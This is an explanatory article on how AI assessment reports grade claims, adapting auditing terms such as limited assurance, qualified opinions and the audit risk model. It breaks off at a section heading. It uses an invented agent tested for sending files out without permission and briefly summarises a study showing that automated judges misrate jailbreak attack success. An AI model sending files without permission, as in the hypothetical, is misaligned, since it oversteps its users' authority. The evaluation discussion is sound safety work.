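# Graded claims in AI assessments: limited, qualified and conclusive conclusions, and the rule that the weakest evidence sets the ceiling

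## What an assessment report claims, and who relies on it

A graded claim is a statement about an AI system, labelled by how strongly the evidence supports it. Suppose an assessor tests a chatbot for leaks of private data and finds none. The assessor could write "we found no leaks", "the chatbot probably does not leak", or "the chatbot does not leak". A reader in a hurry may mistake the first for the third, which grades are meant to prevent.

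Assessors of AI systems have taken some of their grading vocabulary from auditing, including the words "limited", "qualified" and "conclusive". In auditing, these were not originally grades on a single scale. Limited assurance refers to how much work the auditor did, a qualified opinion is a favourable opinion with a stated reservation, and auditors mostly use "conclusive" to say that their evidence is not conclusive. Some assessors also combine grades by a rule that a conclusion can rank no higher than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. The grades and the rule apply to claims. A claim is a statement about a system that an assessor wants readers to accept, together with its stated scope, and a claim class is a named grade for how strong a claim the evidence permits.

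Most readers of an AI assessment cannot check it, which is the reason to borrow from auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, lists AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the people who need to know whether promised safeguards exist. Many of the details are confidential, often legitimately, and interpreting them takes expertise. Companies rarely publish the precise conditions of a test, whether its result carries over to other settings, or whether somebody softened or withheld the bad findings. Other industries deal with the same problem by letting an independent auditor see the private material and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use.

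### An invented case

In this invented example, a company has built an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. An outside assessor runs the agent 300 times to check whether it sends files out without permission, and observes no failures.

- The assessor had API access only: it could send the agent tasks and look at what came back, but could not examine the model itself.
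- It had no reasoning records, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts.
- It checked half of the results by hand.
- The test environment differs from the conditions of real use.

The developer now wants to write that "the agent does not send files out without permission". Nothing in the case suggests that this is false. The only question is whether 300 clean runs, obtained in this way, justify the claim.

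### The parties

Accountants call work of this kind an assurance engagement. An independent practitioner gathers evidence and reports a conclusion to people who rely on someone else's information. The definition goes back to *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial accounts. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants (MIA) has a later update, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). The framework published with the 2013 standard gives an engagement five elements: a relationship between three parties, a subject, criteria, evidence and a written report.

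The responsible party, which is the developer in the invented case, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner is the assessor. The intended users are the people the assessor expects to use the report, such as a firm deciding whether to let the agent into its file system or an insurer pricing the risk. The developer may be one of the users but cannot be the only one, and the practitioner can be neither the responsible party nor a user. So when a developer tests its own agent and publishes the result for customers, there are only two parties, however careful the testing. The users can still come from the developer's own organisation. *The five elements*, an explainer from the British accountancy body ICAEW, allows for an engagement in which managers run the operations being examined and the board of the same organisation wants the assurance.

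The engaging party is whoever commissions the work, and the IAASB allows the responsible party to take that role. This matters for AI because there is little standard practice to limit what the commissioning company can do. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant private access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessor's work.

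Engagements also differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, somebody other than the practitioner, often the responsible party, measures the subject and states the outcome. The practitioner then concludes whether that statement is free from material misstatement, meaning errors that could reasonably change a user's decision. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring too. The invented case is much closer to a direct engagement, because the assessor itself ran the agent. The assessor's conclusion is therefore about the agent's behaviour as the assessor measured it. The developer's sentence came afterwards, and nobody has yet checked it against the measurements. Under the IAASB's rules, the developer could not turn the work into an attestation engagement by attaching a statement accepting responsibility for the results.

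### Criteria, evidence and conclusion

Criteria are the benchmarks an evaluator uses to measure the subject, and different benchmarks give different answers about the same thing. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by counting the complaints the company resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another counts repeat purchases over the next three months. "Sends files out without permission" is also open to different readings. Evaluators could disagree about whether it covers an agent that pastes two paragraphs of a file into a web form, or whether a user who writes "get this to the client" has also given permission to send the attachment. Suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results with them. The report's users must also be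 able to find out which criteria were applied.

Lowering the grade of a conclusion does not make an unsuitable criterion suitable. The IAASB states that criteria unsuitable for a high level of assurance are also unsuitable for a limited one. If the developer and the assessor never agreed on what "permission" means, calling the conclusion "limited" leaves the reader just as unsure what the agent did not do.

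*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. In claim validation, the evaluator checks whether the system performs as the developer claims, within the stated limitations. In the other kind, the evaluator measures the system against criteria independent of the developer's claims. Claim validation lends itself better to yes-or-no findings, and consumer protection law often provides a remedy when a commercial claim is false. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the claim, and a sufficiently narrow claim is easy to meet. This is presumably why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify company claims and also evaluate the company against outside standards, with the freedom to define their own metrics.

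Auditors judge evidence by its quantity (sufficiency) and its quality (appropriateness), which covers relevance and reliability. Better evidence reduces the amount needed, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. If the assessor in the invented case had run the agent 3,000 times instead of 300 in the same environment, it would know much more about how the agent behaves there, but the environment would still differ from real use by just as much.

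The IAASB also offers some rules of thumb about reliability, though it cautions that each has important exceptions. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from outside the responsible party, when the practitioner observes it directly rather than inferring it or hearing about it, and when it is a written record rather than a later recollection. Consistent evidence from different kinds of source gives more assurance than the same items taken singly. The invented assessor does fairly well on the first two rules because it ran the tests and watched the outputs. It does badly on variety because it has no reasoning records and no view of the model, which leaves it with one kind of evidence and no way to check whether the outputs are misleading.

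The report then gives a conclusion, which goes further than a list of findings. "We ran the agent 300 times and saw no file leave without permission" is a factual finding. Accountants offer a separate service, the agreed-upon procedures engagement, for clients who want findings of that sort without a conclusion. When a report does draw a conclusion, the reader needs to know its terms. The Center for Audit Quality, an American auditors' group whose comment NTIA quotes, says the critical information in an accountant's report includes the criteria, the level of assurance, the responsibilities of auditor and management, and any limitations.

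Time is one of those limitations. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers the period of the engagement, and under the IAASB's framework the practitioner gives no conclusion about whether the process will keep working. This limitation matters more for AI systems than for most subjects, because the model, the software around it and its users' habits all keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse when those conditions fail. The developer's sentence gives no date or version number, so a reader would naturally take "does not" to cover next month's update as well.

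Under the accountants' standard, a practitioner whose work is not an assurance engagement should make that clear in the report and avoid using the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" inappropriately. Someone who is not an accountant may claim to follow the standard only if they meet ethics and quality control requirements at least as demanding as the accountants' own. These rules don't bind an AI testing firm that has never claimed to follow the standard, but readers who see the word "audit" in its report may still assume that the firm met the same requirements.

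### Three questions in one grade

If the report on the file-sending agent carries a single grade, "medium", that grade could apply to at least three things.

The grade could describe how well the system did, in which case the agent has a perfect score, with no failures in 300 runs. It could describe how strong the evidence is, in which case the restricted access, the missing reasoning records and the partial hand-checking would all lower it, although none of them is a fault in the agent. Or it could describe how widely the claim applies, whether to these 300 runs, to this version in this environment, or to whatever the agent does for any customer.

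How well an agent did, how strong the evidence is and how widely the result applies can vary independently. If an agent sent files out in 40 of 300 runs, and an assessor with full access checked every result by hand, the agent did badly and the evidence for that is excellent. A faultless test of one narrow task would give a good result on excellent evidence, but the result would apply to almost nothing beyond that task. A rating of "medium" could describe any of the three, and a customer should respond differently to each. If the agent did only moderately well, the customer might keep it away from sensitive files. Thin evidence is a reason to ask for more testing, and a narrow result is a reason to use the agent only under the conditions that the assessor tested.

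Even a perfect score must be interpreted carefully, because an agent can pass every test run without having a low failure rate. An agent that sends out a file at random in one run out of every 500, on average, would complete 300 independent runs without a failure about 55% of the time. Its score would then be the same as that of an agent that never fails.

Evidence and reach are harder to separate than performance and evidence, because evidence is strong or weak only for a particular claim. An evidence dimension is one separately graded aspect of the evidence, such as access, scoring or match to real use. Match to real use hardly matters for the sentence "in 300 runs in the test environment, the assessor saw no file leave without permission", which doesn't mention real use. It matters a great deal for the developer's sentence, even though the assessor's records are identical in both cases.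 A grade for the evidence therefore means little until somebody has written down the exact claim. A developer who dislikes the grade can honestly improve it by providing better evidence or making a smaller claim.

### What the steps between grades mean

Grades such as low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which ranks things without fixing how far apart they are. The psychologist S. S. Stevens named this type of scale, and his *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) uses the hardness of minerals as a classic example. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which one scratches which. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but a table in *hard headedness* (2014), a text on measurement, gives their measured hardness as 200, 400 and 1,500. The step from corundum to diamond is therefore five and a half times the size of the step from topaz to corundum, though each is one rank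 on the Mohs scale.

The gap between minerals can be measured, but there is usually no second instrument for measuring the gap between grades of evidence, which makes averaging them risky. Suppose report A has low access and high scoring quality, while report B is medium on both. If low, medium and high are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both reports average 2. If they are coded as 1, 2 and 10, A averages 5.5 and B averages 2. If they are coded as 1, 9 and 10, A still averages 5.5 but B averages 9. All three codings keep the grades in order and describe the same evidence, and nothing in the words "low", "medium" and "high" favours one coding over another.

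Stevens granted that such averages often lead to fruitful results in psychology, and he did not want to outlaw them. He attributed the error to how unequal the steps on the scale are. An assessor with good reason to think the steps are roughly equal could reasonably average the grades. Otherwise, it is safer to use operations that depend only on order, such as taking the lowest grade in a set. A's lowest grade is low and B's is medium under all three codings.

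## Limited assurance and qualified opinions in auditing

The wording of an auditor's report shows both the level of assurance, which is either reasonable or limited, and the type of opinion. An opinion without reservations is called unmodified or, informally, "clean". The alternatives are a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer of opinion.

Audit standards don't rank "limited" against "qualified", because an auditor can give a qualified opinion with either limited or reasonable assurance. An AI assessor who puts both terms on one scale has to decide which ranks lower.

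### How much work the auditor did

An audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, which the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines as a high, but not absolute, level of assurance. The auditor gathers evidence until audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, is acceptably low. This risk never reaches zero because auditors usually test samples, managers may withhold information, and auditors have no power to search the building and no expert training in spotting forged documents. As a result, most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. IAASA, the Irish audit regulator, uses the same definition in its latest revision, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), which applies to accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2026.

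Limited assurance is the lower level. The practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of missing something. A review, the lighter alternative to an audit of accounts, gives limited assurance, and so do many engagements on other subjects. The IAASB has separate standards for reviews of accounts. For other subjects, the requirements for the two levels stand side by side in ISAE 3000 (Revised), and the main differences are these:

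| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely | Identify and assess the risks of material misstatement |
| The company's controls | Consider the process that produced the information | Evaluate the relevant controls and check that they exist; test whether they work if the conclusion relies on them |
| Usual evidence | More weight on questions to staff and comparisons of figures | More weight on tests of controls and evidence from outside sources |
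| Comparisons of figures | May check only the direction of a trend, using coarser data | Must be precise enough to reveal a material misstatement |
| Remaining risk | Acceptable, but higher than for reasonable assurance | Acceptably low |
| Form of the conclusion | Whether anything came to the practitioner's attention | A positive opinion |

Suppose an online shop states that it dispatched 98% of last year's orders on time. For limited assurance, a practitioner might ask the warehouse staff how they record dispatch times, compare the quarterly figures with those of the year before, and look up a few dozen orders. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would probably also test the software that records dispatch times, compare monthly rather than quarterly figures, and check a larger sample of orders against the courier's records.

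After the fuller work, the practitioner could end the report with "In our opinion, the shop's figure is correct in all material respects." The conclusion after the lighter work would be closer to "Based on the procedures we performed and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the figure is materially wrong."

Before writing that "nothing has come to our attention," a practitioner in a limited assurance engagement must do further work on any suspected material misstatement. That work must continue until it is clear either that the matter is unlikely to cause a material misstatement or that it does cause one. If the warehouse reports record punctuality in a quarter when half its staff were on strike, the practitioner cannot dismiss the suspicion as beyond the scope of a limited engagement. The work can stay light only while nothing looks wrong,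 so the errors most likely to go undetected are those that leave the totals looking normal and that the staff either don't know about or don't mention.

Limited assurance must at least be meaningful, which the IAASB explains as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". What counts as meaningful depends on who the users are and how much an error would harm them. In some engagements the harm would be so great that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful.

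Limited assurance can lie anywhere from just above the minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same label may describe very different amounts of work. The IAASB therefore requires every report to summarize the procedures, and it considers that summary essential to understanding a limited conclusion. It also requires a standard sentence saying that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. That wording fits awkwardly at the top of the range, since even a practitioner who did nearly as much work as an auditor has to include it. Readers can tell how much work was done only from the summary.

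### The audit risk model

Auditors have a simple way to relate the amount of work to the risk that remains. In AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition*, a page from a company that trains accountants, the formula is a multiplication:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no controls against it. It is higher for complicated calculations and uncertain estimates than for something like a bank balance. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent such a misstatement, or to catch and correct it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures would then miss it. Inherent risk and control risk exist whether or not anyone audits the company, so the auditor can change only detection risk.

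Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5%, and estimates inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. Then:

0.05 = 0.8 × 0.5 × detection risk

detection risk = 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125

The auditor has to plan enough work to miss at most 12.5% of the material misstatements that get past the company.

The calculation is easier to picture with 1,000 similar companies. In 800 of them, a material misstatement would arise if nobody checked. The companies' own controls prevent or correct half of these, which leaves 400. If the auditors miss 12.5% of the 400, then 50 companies still have a material misstatement, or 5% of the 1,000.

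That 5% is not necessarily the chance that a clean opinion is wrong. Suppose the companies correct all 350 misstatements that the auditors found. All 1,000 then receive clean opinions, and 50 of those opinions, or 5%, are wrong. Now suppose that all 350 companies refuse to make corrections, so the auditors give them modified opinions. Only 650 clean opinions remain, and 50 of them are wrong, which is nearly 8%. (Both figures ignore false alarms, where an auditor objects to accounts that were fine. The IAASB leaves those out of audit risk and regards the danger as ordinarily insignificant.)

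An auditor can still reach reasonable assurance when a company's controls are weak, but it takes more work. If the controls were worthless, control risk would be 1, and detection risk could be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or 6.25%. The auditor would have to halve the chance of missing a material misstatement, perhaps by testing more transactions or asking more customers to confirm what they owe.

Detection risk can be split between the auditor's detailed tests and other checks. An appendix to an American audit standard related the risk that a detailed test misses a material misstatement to inherent risk, control risk and the chance that the auditor's other checks fail. The PCAOB, which regulates audits of public companies in the United States, deleted the paragraph containing this formula for fiscal years from December 2010. Suppose comparisons of figures would miss half of all material misstatements.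 The detailed tests could then miss a quarter of those the comparisons missed, because 0.5 × 0.25 is 0.125, the limit in the original example.

This works only if the two kinds of check fail independently. If both rely on the same falsified sales ledger, the comparisons could miss every misstatement that the detailed tests miss. The combined miss rate would then be 25%, and audit risk would be 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, twice the target. An auditor who adds checks that share a weakness can therefore greatly underestimate audit risk.

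None of these numbers comes from the international standards. The IAASB says some auditors find a mathematical model useful for planning, but it lets auditors express risks in words instead. It treats risk assessment as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement. Its 2013 text also let auditors assess inherent and control risk together. According to IAASA, auditors under the Irish rules must now assess the two separately, but they still don't have to give either a number.

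The standards don't set a percentage for limited assurance either. A practitioner could decide to tolerate an overall risk of 15%, which would allow a detection risk of 37.5% in the example above, but the standards give no reason to choose 15% over 10% or 30%. According to the guidance in ISAE 3000, the planned level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified, so "limited assurance" does not mean "85% sure".

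### Limited assurance in sustainability reporting

The European Union probably makes the largest current use of limited assurance outside financial accounts. Under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), companies above a certain size report on matters such as their emissions and working conditions, and an independent practitioner gives limited assurance on what they report. The criteria are the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which companies use to disclose what the European Commission (2026) calls impacts, risks and opportunities.

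The EU originally left open a later move to reasonable assurance. The law firm Arthur Cox says the Omnibus I Directive, which cut back the reporting rules, still requires outside assurance, but only at the limited level. According to HSF Kramer, another law firm, the directive came into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write its CSRD changes into national law.

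The Commission has until 1 July 2027 to adopt a limited assurance standard, according to Accountancy Europe's (2026) summary of the directive. In the meantime, most practitioners rely on ISAE 3000. The accountancy firm MHA notes that no EU law requires it, though France, Italy and Spain based their national standards on it.

In 2024, the IAASB also issued a standard specifically for this field, the *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (ISSA 5000). It covers both limited and reasonable assurance and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The Commission may draw on ISSA 5000 for the EU standard, which it has to adopt separately.

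The criteria are changing as well. The Commission adopted simplified reporting standards on 3 July 2026. By 4 September the period for objections had ended without one from the European Parliament or the Council, and three days later the law firm Linklaters (2026) noted that the only remaining step was publication in the EU's Official Journal. For the next few years, two European companies could both publish reports with limited assurance even though their practitioners followed different national standards and applied different versions of the criteria. An investor comparing the reports would need to check which standard and which version of the criteria each practitioner used.

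Suppose a cement maker reports that its kilns emitted 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A practitioner doing limited assurance may ask the plant engineers how they calculated the figure, compare it with last year's, and check that it moved in the same direction as cement output. If output rose by a fifth while emissions fell by a tenth, the practitioner needs an explanation, such as a change of fuel. The engineers' answer may be enough if it fits with what the practitioner already knows about the plant. But if a meter had read 15% too low for the past three years, reported emissions would still move with output, the engineers would believe their own figure, and the practitioner could honestly report that nothing had come to their attention to suggest it was wrong. Someone doing reasonable assurance would have a better chance of finding the fault, because that work more often includes checking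 the meters or comparing the figure with the fuel supplier's invoices.

### Reservations about the result

The level of assurance reflects how thoroughly the auditor examined the accounts, while the type of opinion depends on the outcome of that work. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the auditor chooses the opinion based on whether the accounts contain a material misstatement or the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to rule one out, and on whether the effects, or possible effects, are pervasive.

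A misstatement is material only if it could reasonably change a user's decision. In a profit of €10 million, an error of €2,000 would not normally be material, but an error of €3 million would matter to a lender. Even a small payment to a director's private company may matter to shareholders because of what it reveals. Small errors can also be material in combination. If an error of €1 million would change a lender's decision, five overstatements of €300,000 are each too small to matter, but together they overstate the profit by €1.5 million.

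Materiality depends on the reader's decisions, so it should not change with the amount of work the practitioner does. A practitioner who gives limited assurance accepts a greater chance of missing a €3 million error, but the error would matter just as much to a lender who relies on the report.

A matter is pervasive if, in the auditor's judgement, its effects spread beyond particular items in the accounts, or if they are confined to particular items that make up a substantial proportion of the accounts. A missing or wrong disclosure is also pervasive if it is fundamental to users' understanding. The answers to the two questions give four combinations:

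| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The standard comes with sample reports, including at least one for each combination.

A company values its unsold stock at what it paid for it, but its accounting rules require the lower of that cost and what the stock would fetch after selling costs. The sample report leaves the amounts blank, but suppose the stock cost €12 million and would fetch €9 million after selling costs, and that the tax rate is 25%. The company should have recorded €3 million more in costs, which would have reduced its tax by €750,000 and its profit by €2.25 million. Because the misstatement is not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts present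 the company's position fairly "except for the effects" of this matter. The auditor must also give the amounts if it is practicable to work them out, so that a reader can correct the accounts.

Suppose a group of companies buys another company during the year but leaves it out of the group accounts because it hasn't yet valued some of the new company's assets and debts. The group should have included the new company's assets, debts, sales and costs using provisional figures. Many lines of the accounts are therefore wrong, and nobody has determined by how much. Because the misstatement is pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, stating that the accounts do not present the group's position fairly.

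**Missing evidence that is not pervasive.** A group owns a stake in a foreign company, and the auditor can't see that company's financial information or speak to its managers or auditors. The stake may be worth what the group claims, but the auditor cannot tell. The auditor again qualifies the opinion, now with the wording "except for the *possible* effects" of the matter.

When missing evidence is pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion, which means declining to express one. This happens, for example, when a group's share in a joint venture makes up more than 90% of its net assets and the auditor can't speak to the venture's managers or auditors. The opening of the report also changes from "we have audited" to "we were engaged to audit".

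The obstacle is almost the same for the foreign stake and the joint venture, since in both cases the auditor was denied access to another company's people and records. The opinions differ because more of the accounts depends on the missing evidence in one case than in the other.

An auditor can also disclaim an opinion because of several gaps in the evidence. In another of the sample reports, the auditor was appointed too late to watch the staff count the stock, and a new computer system had caused many errors in the customer accounts, which managers were still fixing. The auditor could not verify the stock or the customer balances by other means, and so disclaimed an opinion on the financial statements.

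The types of audit opinion don't form a complete ordinal scale, because an adverse opinion doesn't fit into a ranking by strength of evidence. The auditor may give one only after obtaining sufficient appropriate evidence, as for a clean opinion, so there may be excellent evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong. An auditor disclaims an opinion when they couldn't obtain enough evidence, and the accounts may still be perfectly right. A bank deciding whether to lend should be wary in both cases, but it would be odd to rank one opinion a step below the other.

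The word "qualified" is similarly ambiguous because it covers both known and unknown errors. A reader can correct for an overvalued stock of cement, but not for a foreign investment that nobody was allowed to examine. In the opinion itself, only the word "possible" shows that the error is unknown. The reader has to turn to the next section, "Basis for Qualified Opinion", to find out what happened.

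The IAASB requires a qualified opinion to appear under the heading "Qualified Opinion". It says auditors should not soften the opinion with phrases such as "subject to", which it considers insufficiently clear or forceful. An auditor's qualification names a particular matter, explains it and excludes it from the opinion. An AI assessor who calls a conclusion "qualified" because its last page contains general caveats is instead using the word in its everyday sense of "hedged".

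### When the auditor can't get the evidence

A scope limitation is a restriction that keeps an auditor from obtaining necessary evidence. Some limitations are beyond the company's control, as when a fire destroys the records or the authorities seize them. Others result from the timing of the work, as when the auditor arrives after the stock count. The most troubling are those that managers impose, for example by keeping the auditor away from the count or refusing to let the auditor ask a bank to confirm a balance.

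If an auditor does not carry out a particular check but can get sufficient evidence another way, the scope is not limited and there is no reason to modify the opinion. An auditor who missed the stock count on 31 December might count the stock in January and work backwards from the records of purchases and sales. Whether that gives sufficient evidence depends on those records.

When managers limit an audit in a way that could lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must ask them to remove the limitation. If they refuse, the auditor reports this to those who oversee them, such as the board, and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If there is no other way, and the possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the effects could be pervasive, the auditor should resign where this is legal and practicable, and otherwise disclaim an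 opinion. The refusal may also change how the auditor judges the risk of fraud elsewhere in the accounts.

Under ISAE 3000, if the party commissioning the work proposes terms so restrictive that the practitioner expects to disclaim a conclusion, the practitioner must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. Some AI testing would be hard to reconcile with this rule. In the invented case of the file-sending agent, an assessor following the accountants' rules would have to ask before starting whether any amount of testing through the API alone could support the developer's sentence. If not, the assessor could propose a narrower statement about the test runs or turn the work down.

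### Any opinion at either level

Since the level of assurance and the type of opinion answer different questions, they can occur in any combination. Strictly, the IAASB uses "opinion" for audits and "conclusion" for other assurance work, but the types are the same. Suppose a haulage company reports its fuel use, and one depot has lost its records. Using simplified wording, the possible reports include these:

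| | All records available | One depot's records missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limited assurance | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the figure is materially wrong." | "Except for the possible effects of the missing records, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the figure is materially wrong." |
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the figure is correct in all material respects." | "In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the missing records, the figure is correct in all material respects." |

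Neither a clean report with limited assurance nor a qualified one with reasonable assurance is obviously better. A customer who deals only with depots that kept their records learns more from the qualified report, because the practitioner examined those depots thoroughly. A customer worried about the depot that lost its records learns nothing about it from the qualified report. The clean report covers that depot, although the practitioner may only have asked the manager and compared a few totals there.

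Limited assurance applies to the whole conclusion because the auditor did less work throughout, whereas a qualification weakens only the part of the conclusion about the matter it names.

An auditor who can't get enough evidence can't simply relabel the work as "limited". Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must not agree to change the terms of an engagement without reasonable justification, and even after a justified change must not disregard evidence already obtained. A practitioner who cannot get sufficient evidence can qualify the conclusion, disclaim it or withdraw. These options apply to both reasonable and limited assurance, since even a limited conclusion needs sufficient evidence, which the practitioner may fail to get. If an AI assessor calls a conclusion "limited" because the developer refused access, an auditor would call the problem a scope limitation and the result "qualified" or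 "disclaimed".

A practitioner can also point out something important in an assurance report without qualifying or otherwise modifying the conclusion. For example, if a company has properly disclosed that its fuel figures depend on an unusual estimate, the practitioner may add a paragraph drawing attention to that, but must make clear that the conclusion is not modified.

### Do auditors take the lowest grade?

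Auditors have no general rule that the weakest piece of evidence limits the whole conclusion. Suppose a company's accounts have twenty main items, and the auditor has sound evidence for nineteen and none for a small foreign investment. If the weakest item set the grade for the whole, the auditor could give no opinion on the accounts. In practice, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that excludes only the investment.

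When the unsupported item is large enough, the result looks much more like a lowest-grade rule. The joint venture made up over 90% of the group's net assets, and because evidence for that one item was missing, the auditor gave no opinion on any of the accounts. The IAASB sets no numerical threshold for how large is large enough. CPA Ireland, a professional body for accountants, tells its students that whether a matter is pervasive is entirely the auditor's judgement. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different opinions about an investment worth 30% of net assets, which gives the client an incentive to hire the more lenient one.

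An auditor's conclusion can also be weaker than any of its parts. Small misstatements add up, as the five overstatements of €300,000 did. In extremely rare cases, the IAASB requires an auditor to disclaim an opinion even though the evidence about each uncertainty is sufficient, because the uncertainties might interact. Suppose a company is waiting for a court ruling, a new loan and the renewal of its largest contract. The auditor may have good evidence about each. But if losing in court would lead the lender to refuse the loan, and the company would then lose the contract, the auditor may be unable to say what the accounts should look like. Under a rule that took the lowest grade, this company would pass, because the evidence about each uncertainty is good.

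In other cases the auditor can make up for a weakness. A company with worthless controls can still get a clean opinion if the auditor does enough testing of its own. In the audit risk model, this testing lowers detection risk to offset high control risk. The model multiplies inherent, control and detection risk, so no single factor decides the result. A reader who saw a poor grade for the company's controls would learn little about how far to trust the opinion unless they also knew how the auditor had responded.

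When an auditor gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole, the same report can't include a clean opinion on one part of them, such as the cash balance, under the same accounting rules. The IAASB's reason is that the clean opinion would contradict the adverse opinion or disclaimer. It might also reassure readers more than the rest of the accounts justifies.

Practitioners can still divide a subject from the start. An auditor may disclaim an opinion on a company's results for the year but give a clean opinion on its financial position at the end of it. This could happen if the auditor missed the stock count at the start of the year but watched the one at the end, since the year's profit depends on both. The auditor hasn't disclaimed an opinion on the accounts as a whole. In other assurance work, ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions on separate aspects of a subject,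 each at its own level of assurance. A company could get reasonable assurance on its electricity use, which it reads off a few bills, and limited assurance on its suppliers' emissions, which it mostly estimates. The electricity figure then keeps its higher level of assurance without making the emissions estimate look more reliable than it is.

Auditing comes closest to a lowest-grade rule when a check has no substitute. The IAASB does not accept difficulty, time or cost as a valid reason to omit a procedure that has no alternative, or to settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. If the only way to verify that a warehouse holds €12 million of cement is to inspect it, thorough work on the payroll, bank balances and tax bill cannot show that the cement is there. How much this weakens the opinion still depends on how large a share of the company the cement represents.

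## What conclusive evidence would be

Auditors must have persuasive evidence, but they rarely get conclusive evidence. The IAASB explains why in ISA 200. Besides the problems of sampling and of documents that auditors cannot search for or authenticate, many figures in a company's accounts are estimates. A phone maker might expect customers to return 4% of this year's phones when an equally competent forecaster would say 5%. The auditor could inspect every phone and still not know which forecast is right, because most of the returns haven't happened yet. Time and money also limit the evidence auditors can gather. Information loses value as it ages, so readers of accounts want an opinion within a reasonable time, and they want it at a reasonable cost.

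The limits are most serious for subjects such as fraud by senior managers, dealings with related companies, and events that could put the company out of business. An auditor who followed every rule may still miss a fraud, and the IAASB doesn't consider its later discovery enough to prove that the auditor broke the standards. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three standards, including the one on audit evidence. That draft, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2026), is open for comment until 15 December.

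The assessor of the file-sending agent faces much the same limits as an auditor. The assessor can test the agent on only a sample of tasks, the word "permission" is open to interpretation, and customers want an answer before the developer replaces the model.

### Conclusive for a particular claim

ISA 200's list of definitions does not include "conclusive". A workable definition is that evidence is conclusive for a claim if no further admissible evidence would overturn the claim. Evidence is admissible here if it bears on the claim as written, under its stated criteria and scope.

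An assessor would have conclusive evidence that, in run 212, an agent sent a payroll file to an outside address without permission if they had the agent's log, the instructions it received and the file that arrived at the other end. 500 clean runs the following week would not weaken that conclusion. The same records provide very little evidence of how often the agent does this.

Hardly anything outside mathematics would meet a literal reading of the definition, since somebody could have forged a log or planted a file. An assessor who uses the word "conclusive" should therefore say which doubts they checked and which they set aside as far-fetched.

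One verified failure is conclusive evidence that the agent can send a file without permission, but no number of clean tests can prove that it never does, because the next run could be the failure. The exception is a claim about a finite list of cases. If a program accepts twelve commands and always responds to each in the same way, twelve tests cover everything. Few AI agents are like that, since users can type what they like and the same request may get a different response tomorrow.

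A claim about a rate lies in between. A single failure neither proves nor refutes "the agent fails in fewer than 1% of runs".

### When someone disputes the failure

A failure is conclusive evidence only after someone has verified it. Suppose the log for run 212 shows a file leaving the machine, and the developer replies that a backup program sent it. Until the assessor finds out which program opened the connection, the run does not prove that the agent sent the file.

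The IAASB's ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to work out what further checks would resolve a conflict between two sources of evidence, and to consider how the conflict affects the rest of the work. The practitioner must weigh contradicting as well as supporting evidence, and record how they dealt with any inconsistency on a significant matter. If the truth about the backup program emerges after publication and might have changed the report, the practitioner must respond, although they have no duty to keep testing after the report's date.

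In other disputes, people agree on what happened but not on whether it counts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concerns attacks that try to make language models produce harmful text. The researchers took responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, collected human labels for 6,642 of them, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four other automated judges. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their mistakes made many attacks look more successful than they were. The judges would presumably do better on a mixture that included plain refusals, since the sample left out responses that the first judge had not flagged, but an automated flag still falls far short of verifying a failure.

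The human labels are also open to dispute. Labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the instructions it gave would not have worked. A reader who worries only about working instructions could agree that every label fits that definition and still not count some of the responses as failures.

### When a proof depends on an assumption

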